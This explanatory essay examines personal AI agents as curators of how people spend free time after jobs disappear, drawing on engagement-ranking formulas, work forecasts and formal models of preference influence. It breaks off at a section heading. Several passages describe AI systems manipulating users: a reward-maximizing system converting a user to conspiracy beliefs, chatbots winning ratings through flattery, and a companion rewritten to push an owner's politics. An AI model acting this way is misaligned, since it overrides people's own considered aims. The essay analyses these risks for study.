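# Personal AI Agents as Curators of People's Projects in a World Without Work

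## From feeds to agents: the problem and its terms

A personal AI agent is software that stores information about one person, makes suggestions without being asked, and carries out tasks for them. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, began releasing one to the American public in September 2026. Some forecasters expect such agents to replace social media feeds as the main way people find activities, groups and goals. Others expect that paid work will no longer fill most adults' lives. If both forecasts come true, a single system could shape most of what a person considers doing, and could do so for years. Nobody has lived that way for long, so any prediction about it has to be based on similar cases.

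An invented example helps define the terms. Dorota is 46 and scheduled deliveries for a furniture warehouse until last spring. Software now does that job, and a public dividend covers her rent and food. She has a free year and no plan for it, though she has vaguely wanted to play the cello since a school concert.

Dorota enjoys some of what the video app on her phone recommends. In March she watched an entire video of a man stripping the varnish off a sideboard, twice, and the app now shows her many videos about varnish. It also shows her cabin tours and a feud between two bakers. Cello videos appear now and then, usually clips of a child prodigy playing a film theme.

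A personal agent would start instead from her messages and calendar. Suppose it has had access to them for two years, including the one message in which she mentioned the cello to her sister. On a Monday it suggests an adult beginners' group that meets on Thursdays at the library, offers to rent an instrument, and proposes moving a physiotherapy appointment that conflicts with the group. She says yes, and by evening she has a cello on order. She never sees the list from which the agent picked the group, which also included a choir and volunteers who count eels in the river.

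### The terms

A *project* is an activity or aim that a person pursues over months or years, such as learning the cello, raising a child or running a club. Dorota's *option set* is the activities, communities and goals that she encounters and considers, rather than all that exist. The eel count takes place ten minutes from her door but is not in her option set. A *post-labor world* is a society in which most adults do not need paid work for income and most do not organize their lives around it. Dorota lives in one if her neighbors also live on the dividend, but not if she alone is out of work.

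A *feed* is a stream of content on one platform, ranked by software that predicts how the user will respond. A *personal agent*, in the full sense, knows one person across many parts of life, keeps a memory of them, makes suggestions without being asked and acts for them. Meta's agent, Muse, is an early example. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can turn a goal into a plan and then work on the plan by itself, including filling in forms and negotiating. An agent differs from a chatbot because it can act. A chatbot can help Dorota word an email to a cello teacher, but an agent can in theory read the teacher's message, work out an answer and send it (Winnipeg Free Press, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

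*Engagement* means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Dorota's two full viewings of the sideboard count as engagement. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. From Dorota's viewings, an observer would infer that she wants varnish. A *considered preference* is what a person says, on reflection, that they want to want or do. Dorota says she would rather practice the cello than watch. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, define considered preferences more strictly, as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer option set and enough self-control. Nobody can observe those choices, so designers have to rely on what people say. That may not match exactly, since Dorota may say "cello" partly because it sounds better than "varnish".

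*Aspiration*, in the philosopher Agnes Callard's sense, means working toward a value that one does not yet fully grasp or hold. Dorota cannot yet hear what a cellist hears in a slow movement. She would be practicing partly to become someone who can, so she cannot yet fully describe her aspiration, whereas she can state a considered preference outright.

### Why feeds favor what is easy to start

The scoring rule inside a feed makes the problem concrete. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, reproduces a simplified version. In shorthand, an item's value is

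V = L + 3C + 10S + 4T − 6F − 7N − 10B

where L, C and S are the probabilities that the user will like, comment on or share the item, and T is the time the user will probably spend on it. F, N and B are the probabilities that the item comes from a fake account, is low-quality news, or is clickbait.

In an invented example, the sideboard clip has a 20% chance of a like from Dorota, 2% of a comment and 3% of a share, and will hold her attention for half a minute. If T is in minutes and the penalties are zero, it scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.3 + 2, or 2.56. A notice for the library cello group has a 5% chance of a like and 1% each of a comment and a share, and will hold her attention for six seconds, so it scores 0.58. The clip scores more than four times as high, and no term in the formula represents whether Dorota will be playing the cello next winter. The notice might not be scored at all, because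 an earlier step cuts the platform's items, potentially millions, to about 500 candidates.

Platforms work this way partly because clicks are easy to record and available within seconds, while it can take a year to learn whether someone is glad they took something up, and platforms may never ask. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds a statistical reason. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgments because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so a system trained to predict behavior will rely on them. The ranking then affects what Dorota watches, and what she watches becomes data for the next ranking.

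Platforms once paid more attention to what users said. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) recounts that the industry largely dropped users' ratings because they were worse at predicting behavior. That test is close to circular, since the record of Dorota's clicks will usually predict what she clicks next better than her own account of what she wants.

The record of what people watch also contains little information about why they watch it. Brown imagines someone who stops scrolling and stays on a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, or it may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may also have hated it, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The data look the same in each case. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes people as having two utility functions, one for their real ends and one that drives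 their choices. On this account, engagement is mainly evidence about the second.

It is much harder to say what should replace engagement, as *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) acknowledged. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports that optimizing for clicks, viewing time and likes is still standard practice. More ambitious measures tend to rely on the same kinds of data. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) estimates "long-term user value" on the image-sharing platform Pinterest from near-term behavior such as saves and long clicks, and treats very short views as a bad sign. This is surely better than counting clicks alone, but the long-term outcome in question is whether people keep using Pinterest.

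People tend to describe themselves flatteringly, so the behavior a feed records can be more reliable evidence about them than what they say. A feed can also turn up something its user would never have requested. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The complaint against feeds, called the engagement-versus-aspiration problem, therefore has to be fairly narrow. A system that ranks by engagement gathers plenty of evidence about what a person will start now and very little about what they hope to become, and it will tend to fill their option set accordingly.

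### What changes when the curator is one agent

An agent differs from a feed in five ways that matter here. It covers all parts of people's lives, lasts for years, takes actions as well as showing content, can ask people in words what they hope to become, and leaves them with fewer outside sources for comparison.

The companies say they want their agents to cover many parts of a person's life. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises an agent that works on a person's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. Software with access to all of these can notice that two projects compete for the same evening, which no video app could do. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes a prototype that suggested its user set aside half an hour, before the next assignment, to finish evaluating a family safety service and update their parents.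 But an error in such an agent can also affect more of a person's life. A feed that wrongly classes Dorota as someone who likes to be alone shows her dull videos, while an agent that makes the same mistake may affect her hobbies, her holidays and which invitations reach her.

Duration matters because aspirations take a long time to develop. Nobody can judge a suggestion to learn the cello in the first month, and only a system still in use two years later could take the result into account. But the agent Dorota has in year five may not be the one she chose. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, imagines a companion that someone has talked to since their teens and that runs on a company's servers under a subscription. A new owner could rewrite its instructions overnight so that it nudges users who have trusted it for half their lives toward the owner's politics.

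An agent's ability to act matters most for the bias toward what is easy to start, because the agent can change what is easy. It can rent the instrument, find the group and clear Thursday evening, the chores that have kept Dorota from pursuing her idea for thirty years. Critics of agents tend to overlook this advantage. But it also lets someone decide which projects get help. Lazar argues that digital intermediaries govern the people who use them by making some things easy and others hard, and that an agent between a person and all their technology would be the extreme case. He thinks the effect could reverse if people ran such agents on their own machines, under their own control. Dorota may also feel that the project is less her own if the agent does the choosing and arranging.

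The most promising difference seems to be that an agent can ask people what they want. Lazar expects such systems to build a picture of people's values, including what they want to want, by talking with them. Lazar and colleagues add that users could read and correct this picture. This is close to the right remedy for the gap between revealed and considered preference, provided people make the effort. Many ignore the controls that platforms already give them, though Brown points out that those controls are crude and that people may find talking more inviting.

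Aspiration is harder to handle, because Dorota cannot describe a value she has yet to acquire. Asking can also influence what a person wants. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer whose wish to paint might take shape only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practicing law. An agent that brings up the cello every week partly creates the wish it records. Yet Ellie House would not have thought to ask for the playlists that set her thinking. As a remedy, Brown suggests that the system tell the person what pattern it has found and ask whether they want more of it.

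The old problem can also recur in conversations with an agent. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train today's models largely on short-term signals, such as ratings of single conversations and choices between two replies. A model trained this way may learn to give the answer that pleases the user in the moment, such as telling someone they could always start their project in the autumn.

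People who rely on an agent also lose the chance to compare sources, and gain little from that loss beyond convenience. Dorota currently gets suggestions from several apps, a library noticeboard and her sister. Lazar and colleagues foresee an agent that searches many sites for its owner and returns one digest. This would save her hours, but she would stop seeing what the digest left out. Lazar and colleagues think fears of a "filter bubble", in which people meet only what already suits them, are exaggerated, because people can already limit themselves in this way and mostly don't, and because users can tell an agent to look for variety. The first reason assumes that people come across other sources, so it is weaker for someone whose agent handles most of her reading and who no longer has colleagues. Friends and relatives also do more than suggest options. In Brown's example, a mother asks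 her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her knowledge of him doesn't come from any system's records, and she can tell him why she asks.

### What a job supplies besides income

Dorota's job used to provide some of that comparison. It also got her up at six, put her in a room with eleven other people, and gave her an answer when strangers asked what she did. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called pay the manifest function of employment and the rest its latent functions, since people generally take a job for the wage and get things like a timetable as a by-product. Paul, Scholl and colleagues list five latent functions: time structure, social contact, collective purpose (feeling useful to others), status, and activity.

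The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue for four goods of work: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. Gheaus summarizes their argument in *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, on Justice Everywhere. The last three goods roughly match items on Jahoda's list. Excellence, the chance to get really good at something, does not, and it is the good that learning the cello could most plausibly provide in place of work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds care and bargaining power, and argues that a society should look at what replaces each function of work instead of counting jobs.

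*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) disputes one of these items, that social contact is a separate benefit of work. It attributes the shrinking social lives of unemployed people mostly to lost money and lost standing. If that is right, Dorota might keep her friends without any help, because she has a dividend and her neighbors are jobless too. The paper also states that a basic income replaces the pay but may leave the other needs unmet.

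An agent could help with some of these things much more than others. The software already runs Dorota's calendar, but she can dismiss its reminders, whereas the warehouse's timetable held because drivers were waiting and her wage depended on it. An agent can arrange contacts, at least as far as a first meeting. Shared aims and standing have to come from other people. The eel counters would respect her because she turned up in January, so the most an agent can do is get her to the riverbank. By either list, then, an agent that sends her out on Thursdays and stays silent until she gets back might do well, while one that keeps her pleasantly occupied in her kitchen would do badly, even though it would score higher on engagement.

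## Forecasts that agents will guide how people spend their lives

Dorota's free year with a cello and an agent depends on two forecasts, that people will have personal agents and that they won't need to work. These forecasts mostly come from different people. Mark Zuckerberg expects everyone to have a personal agent, but he also expects AI to create jobs. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has predicted that work will become optional, but he talks mainly about robots. Economists and skilled forecasters have made numerical estimates for parts of the second forecast, and they are far more cautious than Musk.

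### Agents as gatekeepers

Zuckerberg has made his forecast in two open letters. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that AI's most meaningful effect on people's lives would probably come from a "personal superintelligence", a system beyond human ability that knows its user deeply and helps them reach their goals and become the person they aspire to be. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting with others. He also expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

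The second letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta dates August 10, 2026, is more concrete. It describes an agent that works around the clock on everything from its user's finances to their hobbies, and Zuckerberg gives examples from his own home. His agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives him feedback. One of his daughters loves to bake, so each weekend the agent plans recipes for the two of them and orders the ingredients.

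The agent doesn't propose the pursuit in any of these examples. The daughter, for instance, already loved baking before the agent ordered any flour. The letter also promises a tutor for new hobbies, but these are hobbies the user is already interested in. On a strict reading, Zuckerberg is forecasting an agent that helps with projects people already have. Only the line about becoming the person one aspires to be suggests an agent that helps choose them. Still, software that tracks everything a person cares about and works all day without being asked would probably start suggesting projects eventually.

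Meta makes the product that Zuckerberg is forecasting. In 2021 he expected people to work and socialize in virtual worlds, the "metaverse", and renamed the company accordingly, but few people spend their days there. One wrong forecast doesn't prove much about the next, but it is a reason to look for claims that can be checked. His forecast about glasses can be checked against sales and usage figures. His forecast about better relationships is harder to check, and most experts expect the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which 68.4% of AI experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The experts were more hopeful about difficult decisions, such as what to do with a free year, with 58.3% expecting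 AI to make people better at them, compared with 36.9% of the public.

Zuckerberg also argues that agents will serve their users well. People will not adopt agents they distrust, he writes, so once billions of people use and scrutinize them, developers will have solved how to align them with individuals' interests. By the same reasoning, feeds would already serve their users' interests, since billions of people adopted them too.

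In May 2026, New_ Public, an organization outside the industry that promotes healthier public spaces online, published the forecast *After the Feed* with its co-director Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011. Alderson (2026), in *WTF is an agentic interface?*, describes it as an 80-page slide deck. *After the Feed* argues that the era of the algorithmic feed is ending and that the "agentic interface", such as a chat with an AI model or a briefing from a personal agent, is replacing it. tchop, a company that sells community apps, summarizes the feed era as running from about 2010 to 2025. A passage quoted in *AI may be the new gatekeepers* describes the agentic interface as having an audience of one and predicts that people will increasingly use it to reach both information and each other. According to Public Media Innovators' *When AI Mediates the World*, the deck also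 points out that agents can draw on a person's inbox, calendar and documents as well as their online behavior.

*We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One* draws on an interview with Angelica Quicksey, New_ Public's managing director. In it, Johnson argues that people increasingly ask an agent what is happening, what to think and what to do. Social platforms are decaying because bots, harassment and machine-made content are driving out real conversation, and likes and follower counts are becoming so easy to fake that they no longer show what other people value. Quicksey fears that each person will end up in a "filter bubble of one", with no information in common with anyone else. Johnson calls this the default outcome if nobody designs against it.

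New_ Public also has an interest here, though a milder one than Meta's. It wants people to build small, member-owned online communities, and the decline of the big platforms would make room for them. Alderson thinks Pariser is worth listening to because he was right about filter bubbles, but Lazar and colleagues think people exaggerated that danger.

A bigger limitation is that the forecast is mostly about news and information, and getting headlines from an agent is very different from getting a hobby from it. Quicksey's point that people ask agents what to do is the closest to Dorota's case, but it also has the least evidence.

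New_ Public also predicts that people will move their social lives into group chats and small communities they trust, since, as tchop quotes the deck, "you probably don't want to hang out with your best friend's agent." That would make Dorota less dependent on her agent, because she might hear about the eel count from a neighbor. But someone has to run these groups, welcoming newcomers and settling quarrels, usually without pay. Johnson writes that burnout is the most common reason such groups collapse. Having an AI do the routine moderation might not help, because research on call centers found that staff burned out faster once software handled the easy calls. People without jobs would at least have more time to share this work, and for some of them it could become a project.

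### Why feeds may last and agents may stick to errands

Survey evidence from early 2026 gives little sign that agents were already guiding how people spent their lives. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, about half used chatbots, but only 24% did so daily and 13% used them to get news, according to Public Media Innovators. These figures predate Meta's agent by seven months, so they may understate current use. *Nicht mehr suchen, sondern wollen* (Fehrensen, 2026), a German newsletter article on personal agents, reports that by October Muse had spent weeks at the top of the American app charts. But an app can top the charts because many people are curious about it, so Muse's ranking doesn't show that anyone relies on it to plan their life.

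Johnson concedes that people will go on scrolling for entertainment, which is a large exception. Dorota watches the man with the sideboard to be entertained, and if she keeps doing so for two hours every evening, the feed will still strongly influence how she spends her time, whatever she uses to read the news. Researchers at Georgetown University are more careful than New_ Public, describing the disruption or replacement of social media and search as a prospect in KGI's *Agentic Information Future*.

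Feeds could also decline without agents replacing them. Reason's *The end of social media* (2026) argues that algorithms and short videos raised engagement but also made social media easier to quit. That is plausible, because someone who mostly watches strangers loses no friends by leaving. People who leave might join a choir or watch television instead, and they would need no agent for either.

Another possibility is that agents become common but people use them only for errands. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Fehrensen quotes, says that agents have "the same blank screen problem we've had since 2022". Users face an empty text box and don't know what to ask for, partly because they can't predict what the model will do well. Fehrensen's own example is an errand, in which Muse compares sneakers, picks a pair to buy and asks for approval.

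In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) writes that her agents emptied her inbox and got her out of the house more. She had expected to spend the time she saved on things she loved, but found herself at ten at night half watching television and asking the agent what discounts she could get. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an agent can handle errands very well and might still have little influence on people's aims, simply giving them more chores to optimize. Both enthusiasts and critics tend to miss this possibility.

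There are also reasons to doubt that agents will be limited to errands. On Stratechery, his newsletter about technology and business, Ben Thompson calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and says providing them is the industry's biggest prize. In his theory, as Fehrensen explains it, markets form around whatever is scarce, and the company that controls the scarce thing can dictate terms to its suppliers. Fehrensen concludes that power will go to whoever learns what people want before they begin to search. A company that wants this position has strong reason to go beyond errands. The blank screen gives it another reason, because the simplest way to help users who can't think what to ask for is to suggest something. Evans's objection therefore applies more strongly to chatbots that wait for a request than to agents that make suggestions without being asked.

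### When might paid work end?

At an investment forum in late 2025, Musk predicted that work would become optional and that people would do it for pleasure, as they now play sports or video games, according to money.ro's *Musk*. In September 2026, he told a G20 meeting that more than a billion humanoid robots would be operating within a decade, each producing five times as much as a person. In an interview released on September 26, he predicted a "universal high income" and wondered whether money would matter at all.

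Three days later, at the White House, he said instead that jobs would change, as they always had, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, takes him to mean that demand for human labor could stay strong during the transition. The two statements may be compatible if abundance comes after the transition. But a forecast that jobs will survive at first and later become unnecessary is very hard to prove wrong when it gives no date for the change.

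Musk's forecast of a billion robots worldwide is easier to check. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports that he has made similar predictions for years and keeps pushing back the date. Musk also stands to gain if people believe the robots are coming. His Tesla pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a goal of delivering one million humanoid robots. Tesla has had trouble building them in large numbers.

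Older predictions about the end of work have fared badly too. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930 that within a hundred years people might work fifteen hours a week. Rich countries have become about as rich as he expected, but full-time work is still normal there four years before his deadline. People used much of the extra productivity to buy more things instead of working less. They might do so again if they can still find paid work.

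The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts gives more careful dates, but for a milestone in AI capability rather than the end of work. The milestone is an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are only approximate because the survey figures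 are medians across a panel.

Many people could keep their jobs after that date. The definition leaves out physical work, so it doesn't cover nurses or plumbers. It also allows the AI to cost five times as much as the person it outperforms, and few employers would pay that for work that people already do well enough. The price might fall quickly, but the end of office jobs would still come some time after the milestone.

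The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Its main measure was labor force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Respondents also forecast what would happen under "rapid" progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

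| Labor force participation in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | 62.6% |
| Congressional Budget Office projection for 2050 | 62.2% |
| Economists' forecast for 2050 | 58% |
| Economists' forecast for 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 59.1% |
| Economists' forecast for 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% |
| Their 80% range for 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 45.5% to 61% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists' central forecast is that most adults in the United States will be working or looking for work in 2050, with unemployment at about 6%. They attribute only about half of the fall in participation to AI, or some 10 million jobs. At the bottom of the range, however, more than half of people aged 16 and over would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

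The economists say they are cautious mainly because new technologies take time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centers are slow to build. This is good evidence for a delay, but weaker evidence that work will survive until 2050 if robots have been doing nearly every industrial task faster than people since 2030. A drop of under eight points in twenty-five years seems small in that scenario, and the economists may be relying too heavily on past technologies, which could replace only some kinds of labor.

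Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI itself would improve. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from the AI company Anthropic. The forecast dates for AI's abilities should therefore probably be earlier. It is less clear how much earlier the dates for jobs should be, because employers, laws and customers change more slowly than models do.

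Zuckerberg rejects the second forecast. In the 2026 letter he predicts more employment over time and says he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for inventing valuable new things than for automating existing jobs. He also expects people to think up new occupations, such as running a one-person studio that designs custom toys, or being a "personal biologist" who works out individual treatments. But he expects a much harder transition if the companies that concentrate on automating office work get ahead.

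The argument about computing power is a version of comparative advantage, the idea in economics that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if the better worker has something more valuable to do. It shows that some work could remain for people, but not that the work would pay enough to live on, because the wage could not rise far above the cost of having a machine do the same task, and that cost may keep falling. Zuckerberg's historical example has a similar weakness. Farm workers moved into factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the work there, but an AI that can learn new occupations as fast as people invent them could do the new jobs too.

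A post-labor world requires machines that can do the work, but people like Dorota also need an income without a job. Whether they get one depends on politics, though Musk assumes they will. The economists expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, yet only 37.4% of these economists support a universal basic income, compared with 47.9% of the public. A country could lose many of its jobs and never introduce Dorota's dividend. Its unemployed would then have plenty of free time, but they would need their agents to help them find money before helping them take up hobbies such as the cello.

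### Putting the two forecasts together

Of these forecasters, Zuckerberg comes closest to describing agents in a world without work, but he rejects that world. In the 2025 Meta letter, he contrasts his plan with that of others in the industry, who he says want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". Yet he also describes a long history of technology freeing people from subsistence for "the pursuits we choose". His future has both the agents and the pursuits, and differs from Dorota's only in that people still have jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explores life after work, but as a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

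Musk advises young people to get a broad education because, in a world full of robots, they will have to know what to ask for. "You've got to convey your wishes to the robot," he says in the interview that Fore reports. He assumes that people will have wishes to convey. Evans's blank screen suggests that many won't, at least when they sit down in front of the machine, and they would face that screen more often if they had no job to go to. An agent that proposes things to do would be useful to these people. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg draws this conclusion, but it follows naturally from combining their forecasts.

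The chance that both forecasts come true can't be greater than the chance of the less likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that agents have a 60% chance of guiding most people's choices by 2050 and that a post-labor world has a 10% chance of existing by then. The two are related, because AI that could do nearly every job could easily plan people's days. If the chance of agents guiding most people's choices rises to 80% in a post-labor world, the chance of both is 8%, compared with 6% if the forecasts were unrelated. In this example, the combination is unlikely mainly because a post-labor world is unlikely.

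Companies are already releasing agents, while even optimistic forecasts put the end of most jobs years away. People would therefore likely start using an agent while they were still employed, probably for errands. By the time they lost their jobs, the agent would have years of their messages and calendars, mostly reflecting their lives as workers. For example, the record of Dorota's warehouse years would include many delivery slots but only one mention of a cello.

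Some people could be in Dorota's position much sooner. Labor force participation is 62.6%, so more than a third of Americans aged 16 and over neither have a job nor are looking for one. Many of them are retired, and others are studying, ill or caring for relatives. Their days are not all free, and they don't live in a post-labor world, since most of their neighbors still go to work. But a retired scheduler with a pension and an agent could face much the same choice about her Thursdays this year.

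## Formal models of a system that can change what a person wants

An agent with two years of Dorota's messages has a record of what she wanted while she worked at the warehouse. Ten years later she may want other things, partly because of what the agent suggested, and its designers have to decide which of her wants it should serve. Several groups of researchers have modeled this problem mathematically. Their models can show that a sensible-sounding rule, such as "do whatever she will be glad of later", could lead a very capable agent to do things she would now reject. The models can't predict how Dorota would respond to an agent.

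### Why more use can mean less value

The easiest case is a feed whose user has fixed wants and limited self-control. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this user to a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host might take this as a compliment and refill the bowl, which would be fine if it held salad, but the guest hopes someone will move the chips to another room.

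In their model, an impulsive side and a reflective side share control of the user, who sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise her reflective side decides. The reflective side gains v from an average item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she opens the app, the expected value of the session to her reflective side and its expected length in items are

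Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the items she watches after she has had enough. Moreishness therefore makes the session longer and less valuable.

In an example with invented numbers, W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, so Dorota wants five videos on average and gains 10 from them. If p is 0, she watches five and leaves. If p is 0.8, she watches nine, and the session is worth only 6. At 0.9 she watches fourteen for a value of 1, and at 10/11 she watches fifteen for a value of zero. If p rises any further, the value is negative, and she stops opening the app because her reflective side decides whether to open it.

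Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes use again leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. A platform that experimented with p would see sessions get steadily longer until people suddenly quit, and it could not have predicted the quitting from the session lengths.

The platform in this model aims to make Dorota happy but can observe only how long she stays. Software working for her would have the same problem. The paper mentions a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for its user, which would also have to favor engaging items if it had only her behavior to go on. So even an agent that served only Dorota could repeat the feed's mistake, unless it asked her what she wanted or found other evidence.

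Moreishness isn't always bad, because things that grip people are often better. Suppose that in the example v rises from 3 toward 4 as p rises from 0 toward 1. The session is then worth most when p is about 0.55, where its value is 11.5 instead of 10. Use can also mislead when nothing is moreish, if it takes people longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An agent could stretch out a cello course in the same way.

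They also prove that use is a fairly good guide to value if no item is very moreish and all items are worth about the same. Those conditions might hold for a feed of science videos, but an agent that chooses among projects can't rely on them, because a winter spent on cello and one spent on varnish differ substantially in value to Dorota.

A platform can look for signs that people keep using it on impulse after they have stopped wanting to. It can ask them how they feel after long sessions, or suggest a break and see who leaves. People who still want more will carry on after the break, while those who were continuing only on impulse will probably leave. An agent could easily run this test by going quiet for a week.

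In the paper's model of menus, each preview on a page has probability p of triggering the user's impulsive side, so the chance that at least one of d previews does so is 1 − (1 − p)^d. When p is 0.2, this is 20% for one preview and 67% for five. This favors an agent that makes Dorota a single suggestion on a Monday, because she is more likely to think it over, but she can't compare it with the choir or the eel count. In some versions of the model, a longer menu also makes the user choosier, so she consumes less and gains more.

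This analysis treats the wants of Dorota's reflective side as her real ones and assumes they don't change. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later models include habit formation. If a year of varnish videos changed her reflective side too, she might watch fifteen a night and approve of every one, and that would count as a large gain in the model.

### When the wants change

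In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person's wants are fixed. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system observes a situation and takes an action, the situation changes with some probability, and the system receives a reward. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

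In a standard Markov decision process, one fixed function determines the rewards. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person could be in, and let the system's actions move the person between states. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's ratings, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

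In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, his ratings total 30 if the system leaves him alone and 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) if it converts him. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted at the time he gives it, will therefore convert him, even though he would have refused at the start.

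Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the ratings can treat them differently. This is probably the paper's most important point for agents that suggest projects. Judging whether a change in Dorota's wants is legitimate requires something other than the ratings, and philosophers have proposed several tests.

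A claim that a system influenced a person requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's wants would have developed if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under it makes the person's wants develop differently from that baseline. The definition doesn't require intention, so it would count if the best-scoring calendar assistant happened to make its users more solitary.

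The objectives differ in whose ratings they add up. Let R(θ, t) be the rating the person would give step t when in state θ. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₕ at the end.

| Objective | Total to maximize | Whose ratings count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person's at each step |
| Final | Σ R(θₕ, t) | The person's at the end, for all steps |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | The person's at the start, for all steps |

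Each of these objectives resembles something engineers already do, under some simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn to maximize engagement over time are close to the real-time objective. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to the final objective. That objective leaves the most room for manipulation, because a system can win people over, for example with flattery, before they give their rating. A system that first learns what someone wants and then pursues it for a long time is close to the initial objective. Dorota's agent would be such a system if it planned her next ten years from her old messages.

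Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't favor any one self. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every state θ that the person could reach,

expected Σ R(θ, t) under the plan ≥ expected Σ R(θ, t) under inaction

Every self the person could become must consider the plan at least as good as having no system. Several plans may pass this test. The ParetoUD objective selects one that no other passing plan improves on for one self without being worse for another.

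Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. One of the remaining four uses the ratings of a single "privileged" self, and the designers have to justify choosing that self. Another uses the ratings of the selves the person would have become without the system, so it gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about. A third maximizes real-time ratings but forbids any departure from the baseline, which often leaves the system with nothing to do. The last optimizes only one step ahead. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be of much use.

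### The reluctant poet and the locked-in believer

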